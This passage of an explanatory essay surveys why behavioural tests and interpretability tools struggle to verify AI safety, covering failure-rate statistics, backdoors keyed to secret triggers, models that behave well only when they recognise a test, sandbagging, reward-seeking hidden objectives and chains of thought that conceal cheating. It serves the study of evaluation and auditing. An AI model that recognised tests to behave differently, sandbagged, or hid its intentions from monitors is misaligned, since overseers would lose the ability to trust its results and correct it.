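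Vaandrager and Melse therefore propose assuming that each extra state is close to a familiar one, rather than limiting the number of extra states. In the faulty turnstile, every state is within two actions of either "locked" or "unlocked". They prove that two established ways of generating tests already detect every fault of this kind within a chosen distance, even though a machine that satisfies the assumption may have very many states. The amount of testing still grows exponentially with the distance, so finding a fault hidden behind a twenty-step combination would remain impractical, but small distances may be enough for ordinary programming mistakes.

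We can regard a language model with fixed weights as a finite machine whose state is the text it has received so far. If it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the text is 1,000 tokens long, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. The number of states therefore has a known limit, but there are far too many to test them all.

### How much a clean record proves

A tester cannot try every question, but she can put a probable upper limit on how often the model fails. Suppose she draws n test questions at random and the model gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. She can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 0.05 when pn = ln 20, or about 3. Her upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

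| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

After 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much wider margin of 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 questions, because it must hold for every possible score. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same calculation to find how many tests are needed to see a failure that occurs once in 1,000 inputs. A tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

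Three billion tests at one a second would take 95 years. A company that ran a thousand a second could finish in about 35 days, but it would also have to mark three billion answers. Few products need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but a service that answers a billion questions a day and fails once in a million will fail about a thousand times a day.

A run of tests without a failure is also weak evidence that a much longer run will be clean. Suppose that, before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next k are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 1,000 clean tests, the tester can be 99% sure that the next ten will be clean, but only about 50% sure that the next 1,000 will be. She could be more confident if she had good reason, independent of the tests, to expect a low failure rate.

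### Conditions that the tests rarely contain

All of these figures assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use. Srivastava studies what happens when they don't. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows nearly every day. Let ε be the share of test inputs in which some condition holds, such as snow, and let δ be the share in use. The problem arises when δ is much larger than ε.

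Suppose the condition occurs once in a million test inputs. The chance that 100,000 random tests miss it entirely is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of including it even once, the tester would need about three million tests.

Suppose the condition holds in 5% of real use. One model always fails under it and never fails otherwise, while a second model never fails. About 90% of the time, the tester will get the same clean record from both, so she must estimate the failure rate in use without knowing which model she has. An estimate of 0%, for example, is right for the second model but 5 percentage points too low for the first. Whatever she estimates, her errors for the two models add up to at least 5 points, so they average at least 2.5. Even if she makes no error the rest of the time, her overall average error is at least 2.26 points.

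Srivastava's general formula for the smallest possible error is (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where m is the number of tests and L is how much worse the model does under the condition. Here it gives 1.13 points, half the figure from the direct argument. The important factor is (1 − ε)^m, which stays close to 1 until m approaches 1/ε.

Srivastava proves that choosing each question in the light of earlier answers does not help a tester if the inputs that cause failure are scattered at random, because she then learns nothing from one answer about where to look next. Each question has the same chance ε of hitting such an input, so 100,000 questions have at most a 10% chance of finding one. However, inputs scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The error that Srivastava proves unavoidable is therefore about one in four million, which would seldom matter.

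The model's builder needs a secret key to create a condition that no tester can find but that is common in use. A hidden check makes the model misbehave only when applying a secret function to the second half of the input gives the first half. Somebody with the key can write such inputs. A tester without it has to guess, and if each half is 100 bits long, each guess has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of succeeding. The result assumes that some functions are practically impossible to reverse without a key, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester cannot run the secret function, because otherwise she could choose the second half, calculate the first, and trigger the misbehaviour. A tester with the weights has a copy of the function, but she would have to find it in them.

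Real models meet only some of these assumptions. Differences between tests and use are common, as with the snow. Srivastava also assumes that the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the condition is absent, but he acknowledges that his results concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models are like this. A car that cannot cope with deep snow will probably steer a little worse in slush. Likewise, the language models that Bie and colleagues tested on addition became less accurate as the numbers grew, so their mistakes on shorter sums gave some warning of trouble with longer ones. Models in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour, come closest to Srivastava's assumptions.

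The tester may also know some of the conditions of use in advance. A company that plans to sell cars in Norway can deliberately test them on 3,000 snowy drives. If all of them go well, the company has an upper bound of one failure per 1,000 snowy drives, however rare snow was in its original data. This method doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought of.

Srivastava argues that a tester who can look inside the model escapes these limits by using a probe that detects whether the condition holds. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when the condition holds and when it doesn't, his formula guarantees an estimate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, from about 1.5 million inputs from real use and as many from testing. But a tester who has inputs from real use and can recognise failures could run the model on those inputs and mark the answers. By Hoeffding's inequality,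 about 18,400 inputs would be enough for the same accuracy and confidence. The advantage in this comparison therefore comes from having inputs from real use rather than from looking inside the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary tests can never reproduce the condition of not being tested. If a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then, its chance ε of failing any one test is zero, and its chance of passing all m tests is (1 − 0)^m = 1, however many tests the examiner runs.

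In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) compares an aligned model, which pursues the aims its developers intend both in tests and in use, with one that has adapted to the tests and behaves differently elsewhere. Both can produce the same results in any given set of tests. He concludes that good behaviour in the tests shows only that a model behaves well under those conditions, not whether it is aligned.

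A model can fit this description without scheming. Evaluation awareness usually means that a model recognises, whether or not it says so, that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro's definition is broader and requires only that the model's responses depend on something that differs between tests and use. It would include a model that has learned to answer carefully whenever a question is laid out like an examination. He distinguishes such fragility from strategic behaviour, in which the model uses the signs of a test to pursue different aims in different settings. The distinction is very important for correcting the model, but his result applies to both because they look the same within the tests.

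To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to behave differently when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation. It complied perfectly when these signs were present, but less consistently when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Ordinary training on examples was enough, without harmful material or an unusually capable model. But because he trained the model to do this, the experiment is not evidence that models learn to do so by themselves.

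Models do seem to be getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. A rise of this kind can distort a score even if the model's behaviour in use does not change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model behaves well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 2% of its tests, it scores

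0.02 × 99% + 0.98 × 90% = 90.2%

If the model recognises 20.6% of the tests, it scores 91.9%. If it recognised 80%, it would score 97.2%. Its developers might think they had made it safer, though it would still behave well only 90% of the time in use.

The distortion depends on how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, which here is the gap between 99% and 90%. Google DeepMind has found that recognising an artificial setting does not reliably improve a model's behaviour. A model that decides a situation is make-believe might take a risk that it would otherwise avoid. A rising rate of evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to measure the gap, but it does not show the gap's size or direction.

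To measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, an examiner could give the model the same task twice, once with an obvious sign of testing and once without, and repeat this for many tasks. This is an ordinary behavioural experiment, like Pfungst's when he hid the questioner's face from Clever Hans. It is better than comparing runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, because those runs may differ in other ways. For example, the tests that models recognise may be clumsier, and clumsy tests may be easier to pass. The experiment is less informative when a model recognises the test even without the sign and does not mention it, so some researchers look for recognition in the model's activations.

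### Ways to improve the tests

A behaviourist can accept all of these results and reply that they are reasons to test better, for example by making tests more like real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test and fully controlled the exhaust fumes only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust while driving them on the road. They did not need to read the software, though their measurements could not establish that the company had cheated on purpose. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had.

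An examiner can calculate how much realism helps. If tests and real requests are mixed in equal numbers, and no method of telling them apart is right more than 51% of the time, the model's failure rates in tests and in use can differ by at most 2 percentage points. If the model failed 5 points more often in use, someone could guess "real" whenever it failed and "test" whenever it didn't, and would be right 52.5% of the time, above the 51% limit. Srivastava gives a version of this result for testers who have only an approximation to real use.

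This protects against a model that is trying to deceive the examiner as well as one that is fragile. But an examiner can try only the detection methods she has, and the model may have a better one. A margin of two points is also far too wide for failures that occur once in a million uses. Short questions are the easiest to make realistic, because the examiner can copy them from real conversations with the users' permission. Tasks in which the model works for hours with files, colleagues and websites are much harder, because the examiner has to invent all of them and any one may look wrong.

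A developer can also keep observing the model after release. In the earlier example, the dangerous condition occurred once in a million tests but in 5% of real use. An observer who checked every answer would have a 95% chance of seeing it within about 60 uses, whereas testing would take about three million tests to give the same chance. Monitoring real use also avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, unless the model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being monitored.

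Monitoring can reveal a failure only after it has happened to a real user. That may be acceptable for a wrong translation, which someone can correct, but not for help with a weapon. Monitors must also recognise failures, and METR's recorded runs suggest that this is harder when a model deliberately does badly than when it cheats.

The third improvement is to search for failures instead of sampling at random. This works well when a near miss looks different from a complete miss. In the earlier example of a turnstile with a secret sequence of twenty coins and pushes, the inspector may need over a million attempts if the turnstile gives no sign of progress. If it clicks after each correct action, she needs at most twenty, because she can try a coin at each step and infer from silence that the answer is a push. Srivastava's scattered inputs are like the silent turnstile, while language models'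 failures on long sums are more like the clicking one.

A search that finds a failure proves that the model can fail, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the rule of 3/n applies only to random tests. Ten thousand unsuccessful attempts to make a model fail do not show that it fails less than once in 3,333 uses. They may be stronger evidence of safety than that if the searchers were skilled and would probably have found any weakness, or much weaker evidence if the searchers kept trying variations on the same idea. A tester can check how good the searchers are by planting a weakness in a copy of the model and seeing whether they find it, but finding it shows only that they can find similar weaknesses.

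### A safety case that relied on tests

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to build a complete argument for safety on behavioural tests. They published a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its conclusion was that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two main steps:

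1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Santos-Grueiro's result makes it hard to establish from a model's responses what it is trying to do. An argument from inability avoids this problem, because developers don't need to know what a model is trying to do if it is incapable of scheming successfully. But the argument depends on the tests showing what the model cannot do, not just what it did not do during them.

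Six outside reviewers examined the safety case one day a week for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests and call the case unusually explicit, but they question both steps.

The reviewers dispute the first step, arguing that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases one mistaken change got past ordinary checks without anyone trying to hide it. The reviewers conclude that a misaligned model with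 similar access might also cause severe harm with a single change.

The CrowdStrike example is good evidence for this. The Knight Capital example is weaker because it falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties. Neither company was trying to stop a deliberate saboteur, which probably strengthens the reviewers' point, because a saboteur could choose the most damaging change.

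The objection to the second step is about how far the tests generalise. For each group of tests, the reviewers asked whether the tasks were a reasonable stand-in for the ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether doing badly meant that it would lack the ability in use. They found moderate support for narrow claims about the tasks themselves, such as that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests. They found only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked that stealth in use, and they reached the same verdict on situational awareness.

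The reviewers gave several reasons. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of tasks, and the tests of stealth were not fully independent, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. DeepMind did not specify whether the deployed model would have tools, long-term memory or other software that it lacked in the tests. In their main text, the reviewers expressed these judgements in words instead of likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the evidence overlapped.

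DeepMind also had no proof that the model had not sandbagged, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. This is a particular problem for an argument from inability, because the bad score then needs explaining as well as the clean record. A model that really lacks situational awareness cannot be sandbagging, since it would need some situational awareness to know that it should hide it. But the examiner cannot tell from the tests whether a model lacks the ability or is successfully hiding it, because it fails them in either case.

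Barrett and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests of black-box models cannot, on their own, justify a decision when a mistake could cause very serious harm. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, where regulators also want evidence about how a company designs its products and manages its work. Their standard is deliberately demanding. Moderate support for a narrow claim is a respectable result for a research paper, and they were unsure whether DeepMind had published the safety case only as research or had used it to decide on the model's release.

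The reviewers also wanted to know how long the conclusion would remain valid. The safety case relies on the model lacking situational awareness and the skills that underlie stealth, but developers work to improve situational awareness and some of those skills because they make a model more useful. The reviewers therefore think that such a safety case should state in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

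## Whether readings of a network's inside can be trusted

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted more than behavioural tests before anyone relied on the case for a high-stakes decision. Evidence from inside the model might help, but examiners need to know how often it misleads. Researchers collect it mainly by training probes, replacing activations, splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders, and tracing circuits. Each method has produced results that showed less than they first seemed to.

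### Training a probe

To train a probe for truth, a researcher takes these steps:

1. She collects statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
2. She runs each statement through the language model and saves one layer's activations at the last word, where the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. She adjusts the probe's own weights until it gives numbers near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
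4. She tests the probe on statements it has not seen.

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it measures how far the activations point in one direction. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence, so if it does well in step 4, the activations contain something that separates the true statements from the false ones. That may not be truth, though, and the model may not use it.

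In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes on several topics and got good results on a topic left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b and then tested the probes on sentences containing "not". The ranges below cover probes on three layers of the model.

| Test statements | Accuracy |
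|---|---|
| Scientific facts, such as "The earth orbits the sun" | 81% to 83% |
| Negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" | 37% to 41% |
| Negated facts, after further training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies | 53% to 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The first probes scored lower, which suggests that "not" tended to reverse their classifications.

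Lennart Bürger and colleagues later proposed an explanation, which Friedman and Duede summarise. Language models seem to have two directions related to truth. One separates true from false in all sentences, while the other swaps its ends when the sentence contains a negation. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe that draws on both directions gives the reading

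at + bts

where a and b are its reliance on the first and second directions. For affirmative sentences the reading is (a + b)t, which has the right sign if a and b are positive. For negated sentences it is (a − b)t, which has the wrong sign whenever b is larger than a. A researcher who trains the probe only on affirmative sentences cannot notice the problem, because both directions work equally well on them.

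More recent probes work better on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements can also work on logical variations of them and on question answering. It also reports that some models have no consistent direction for truth, and that more capable models tend to have a clearer one.

Negation was an easy failure to find because everybody knows what "not" does to a sentence. Friedman and Duede worry about properties that nearly always accompany truth, such as being widely believed by experts. Most true sentences in a list of school facts are also believed by most people. An examiner could separate truth from popular belief by testing popular errors such as "Bats are blind", but she can do this only for rival properties she has thought of.

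### Probes as lie detectors

Developers want to use such probes to catch models lying, but a model can mislead people without saying anything false. For example, a seller asked whether a car has ever broken down might reply that it passed its inspection last week. If the car did pass, the reply contains no falsehood for a probe to detect. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably mislead in this way.

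Probes trained on deception itself have done well in some tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. But the rarer deception is, the larger the share of flags that are false. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then in a million answers the probe would catch 950 to 990 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and also flag about 9,990 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. A developer could use such a probe to choose which answers to examine more closely, but not to conclude that a particular answer is a lie.

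Detectors also tend to work best on the kind of lie that researchers used to build them. The UK's AI Security Institute describes tests of four lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When researchers instructed the models to lie, the detectors did better on more capable models. The researchers also made 13 models whose training included lying. Every detector that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models. Anthropic mentions that detectors may learn the wrong features if the lies they were trained on did not come from the model being tested, which could explain such failures.

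### Replacing activations

A probe shows that information is present in a network, and replacing activations can show whether that information affects the network's output. Nikankin and colleagues replaced activations to find the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for short sums. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how researchers score the effect of a replacement. Here the score measures how strongly a model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" as the next word.

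1. The researcher runs "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. The score is 4.
2. She runs "The capital of Italy is". The score is −4.
3. She runs the sentence about Italy again, but overwrites one component's activation with the one she saved from the sentence about France. The score rises to 2.

The replacement moved the score by 6 out of a possible 8, so this component accounts for 75% of the difference between the two runs. It evidently carries information that distinguishes France from Italy in these sentences, but it may do something else in others. A component that accounts for little of the difference may matter too, since another part of the network can sometimes make up for the change.

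An intervention can also produce an effect that never occurs when the network runs normally. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that replacing activations can switch on a "dormant pathway", a route through the network that is usually unused, and so give a false picture of the mechanism.

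A network with two units shows the problem. Unit A is 1 for a French text and −1 for an English one, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit B is always 0, and the network's output is a copy of B, so the output never depends on the language. If a researcher measures the sum of the two units, she gets 1 for French and −1 for English, so she thinks she has found where the network represents French.

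To test this, she moves an English text's activations along her chosen direction, raising A and B equally until their sum is 1. A goes from −1 to 0 and B from 0 to 1. The output changes from 0 to 1, and she concludes that the network uses this direction to tell French from English. She could discover her mistake by changing the units separately, because A has no effect on the output and B never varies with the language.

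Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation can still be useful if it lets people predict and control what a network does. The researcher in the example has found a way to control the output, but she would be wrong to expect the network to treat French and English texts differently unless she intervenes.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the features a network uses without being told what to look for. It is a small additional network, which researchers train on the activations of the one they are studying. Because of superposition, those activations may combine many features, each with its own direction. The autoencoder works like this:

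1. It receives the activations of one layer, x, and turns them into a much longer list of numbers, z₁ to zₘ, most of which are zero.
2. It has a direction, d₁ to dₘ, for each number on the list, and rebuilds the activations as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.
3. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) as small as possible. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the z's at zero, and λ sets how heavy it is.
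4. Another language model reads the passages in which a given z is largest and writes a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms".

Researchers often check a feature's label by giving it to a language model and asking the model to pick out the words where the feature was active. A good score shows that the label describes when the feature is active, but not that the original network uses the feature.

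Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover the right features by building artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. These features were 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time and some much more common than others. Four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which people would usually consider a good result. But three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth found 43%. All four found mostly the common ones.

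The failure does not always occur. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them. In that easier test, another design accounted for about 67% of the variation but closely matched only three of the 3,200 directions. An examiner of a real network could not tell from the quality of the reconstruction whether a design had recovered nearly all the features or almost none, because she doesn't know the features in advance.

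Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random or nearly random. These versions scored about as well as fully trained ones on the usual measures, including how well the labels fit (0.87 against 0.90) and how well one fact about something could be changed without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, each direction could move away from its random start as long as the cosine of the angle between the two stayed at 0.8 or more. This still let it learn a good deal, since such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its start. Even so, these scores can't be used to tell an autoencoder that was free to find the features from one that was not.

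In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models from the Pythia family, some fully trained and some with random weights. The models with random weights had learned nothing, yet the labels for many of their features scored about as well as the labels for the trained models' features, especially in the larger sizes.

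Even a random network usually gives the word "river" a different pattern of activations from the word "table", so an autoencoder can find a feature for "river" and a labeller can describe it correctly. The label then describes the text more than it describes anything the network has learned. However, Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the usual scores missed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract ideas. In the random models, most features responded to only one word or a few at every layer.

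Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether the features help with a practical job. They trained probes to answer 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline came from the front page of a newspaper. Some probes used ordinary activations and others used an autoencoder's features. For each question, they chose the method that did best on spare data, as a careful engineer would, and measured its accuracy on new data. Including the autoencoder probes among the methods they could choose from made the average result slightly worse. Including them also didn't help when data were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

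This is strong evidence that someone who already knows which property to look for should start with a simple probe. It is weaker evidence against using autoencoders to suggest properties nobody had thought of, because the researchers chose every question in the comparison beforehand.

### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a set of units in a network, along with the connections between them, that does a particular job. Researchers can look for one by replacing activations throughout the network to find the components that affect the answer, and checking that these components can do the job without the rest. They then try to say what each component contributes.

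Researchers often trace circuits in a substitute for a large language model rather than in the model itself. Friedman and Duede describe how researchers build the substitute by replacing parts of the model with simpler components trained to give the same outputs with far fewer activations. This makes the circuit easier to follow, but the explanation applies to the original model only as far as the substitute works in the same way, which matching outputs do not guarantee.

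Méloux and colleagues asked whether a network has only one circuit and whether a circuit has only one explanation. They trained a network with two inputs and two layers of three hidden units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answer for all the inputs. Each of these circuits had an average of 535.8 possible explanations in terms of simple logical steps, or more than 45,000 altogether.

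One reason is that a unit's activations can fit more than one description. Suppose that a unit adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If an inspector counts any activation above 0.5 as "yes", the unit tells her whether at least one input is 1. If she counts only activations above 1.5, the same unit tells her whether both are 1. She could then give two different accounts of how the network works:

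- It works out whether at least one input is 1, and then rules out the case in which both are.
- It works out whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and then answers yes if either is true.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms and looked for units in the network that might carry out each step. They then changed those units to see whether the network's answer changed as it would if the network were running that algorithm. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and between them their steps could be matched to the network's units in 159 ways.

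Explanations are therefore underdetermined inside the network too. The problem seemed to get worse with size, at least among small networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers alone.

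In some respects, these figures make the problem look harder than it is. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to do up to four tasks at once, the number of explanations fell. They also count two explanations as incompatible when they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network may contain two copies of the same step, and then both explanations are true.

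### What interventions can rule out

Interventions can rule out some explanations by testing claims that can't be tested from a network's responses alone. Researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations and ruled out the possibility that the model ignored the board position their probes had found. An inspector can likewise distinguish between some explanations of the "exclusive or" network by adding noise, removing units that an explanation leaves out, or changing several units together. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the parts of a network it omits as well as those it includes.

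Some choices about how to describe a network will remain even after every possible intervention. An inspector who has the weights of the two-input network can calculate how any change affects every unit, so she lacks no facts about how it works. She may still have to decide whether to describe a unit as "at least one" or "both". Her problem is milder than that of a psychologist who cannot tell whether people store pictures or descriptions, because the psychologist may be missing facts that would settle the matter.

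Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique as long as it is useful for prediction and control. An engineer who wants to prevent a particular error could accept this. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model has a hidden aim, if two equally accurate accounts of its activations disagree about whether it has one.

### Audits with a planted secret

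Researchers can test these methods by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking other people to find it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported doing this with a model they had trained to seek high marks from the programs that score answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

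The successful teams, unlike the fourth, had access to the model's weights and could search its training data, which included documents about the scoring programs. They also used sparse autoencoders and clever prompts. The exercise is good evidence that auditors need more than conversation with a model. Seth and Sankarapu present it as a success for tools that look inside a model, but it does not show how much each kind of access contributed.

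AISI led a harder exercise on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests, and three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the second team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model and were more useful than reading the answers, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. The team had trouble checking whether a warning was correct. Tossing a coin for each of the five models would give at most one right answer 19% of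 the time, so the result does not show that the methods were worse than guessing.

In the second phase, the team could train the models. Training on a single worked example restored a sandbagging model's full ability on the test the example came from. The team then found the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly, because a worked example sometimes improved an honest model too. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a way to remove sandbagging, even when it cannot show whether there was any. They warn that models that sandbag without having been deliberately trained to do so might respond differently.

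In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared more tools on more models. They planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always converse with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

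| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Having it write what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Writing the beginning of its answer for it | 51.6% |
| Altering its activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools in the table work from outside, and each used a helper model to write a wide variety of prompts for the auditor. Without the helper, the same techniques scored about 35%, so most of the benefit came from that variety.

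On one type of model, the five tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type.

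These results depend on the auditor as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping, because the auditor seldom used the tool, could not pick out the relevant evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable auditor might learn more from an autoencoder. The comparison still counts against the assumption that looking inside a model must be the better way to find its faults.

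Internal tools are more clearly useful when an auditor knows what to look for and suspects that it affects the model's answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reports an experiment that suppressed activations associated with recognising a test. In some tests, the model then behaved badly more often. An outside examiner can remove obvious signs of testing from the prompt, but cannot suppress any recognition of a test that the model leaves unstated. Suppressing activations may also disrupt other parts of the model's processing, so the experimenter has to compare the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated activations.

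### The model's own account

A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, may describe its mechanism no more accurately than other things it writes. Anyone can read this text, which makes it seem an easier way to learn about the mechanism, but it is also a response that the model learned to produce in training.

Psychologists met a similar problem with people's accounts of themselves. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, no one mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

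Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by thinking of what would plausibly lead someone to make it. These explanations are correct when the real cause is plausible, but they miss odd causes, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it described its addition as carrying the one, which is a plausible account of how someone adds.

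Unlike the shoppers' explanations, a chain of thought comes before the answer and may help to produce it. An examiner can test this by changing a step. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and the total is 408. The examiner changes 340 to 350 and lets the model continue from there. If it now answers 418, it is using the written step. If it still answers 408, it may have noticed the error or found the answer in some other way.

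A model may also leave out something that influenced it when explaining its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, though both models are now old. The experimenters knew the hint had influenced the answer because they could ask the same question with and without it, which is harder to do with a shopper who has already seen the stockings.

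Following a hint takes little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. But a long calculation may require it to write down intermediate results, because it does only a limited amount of computation for each token. A chain of thought should therefore be more informative about difficult reasoning than about a simple bias. This may partly explain why METR found the chain of thought useful for detecting deliberate underperformance.

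Training can make a model's chain of thought a less reliable record of its reasoning. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, the model went on cheating but wrote about it less. An examiner who relies on a chain of thought therefore needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote there.

One of the lie detectors in the tests AISI describes was a language model that judged the chain of thought. The detectors that performed much worse on models trained to lie were those based on activations and word probabilities. This doesn't establish that the chain of thought is better evidence, because the researchers had used it to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs, and so had selected models whose reasoning revealed those beliefs.

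### Checking an inside reading against behaviour

Researchers usually check whether an internal reading is correct by comparing it with behaviour. To train a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, they need examples of requests it refused and others it did not. A behaviourist may reasonably ask what the probe can add, since all its training labels came from behaviour.

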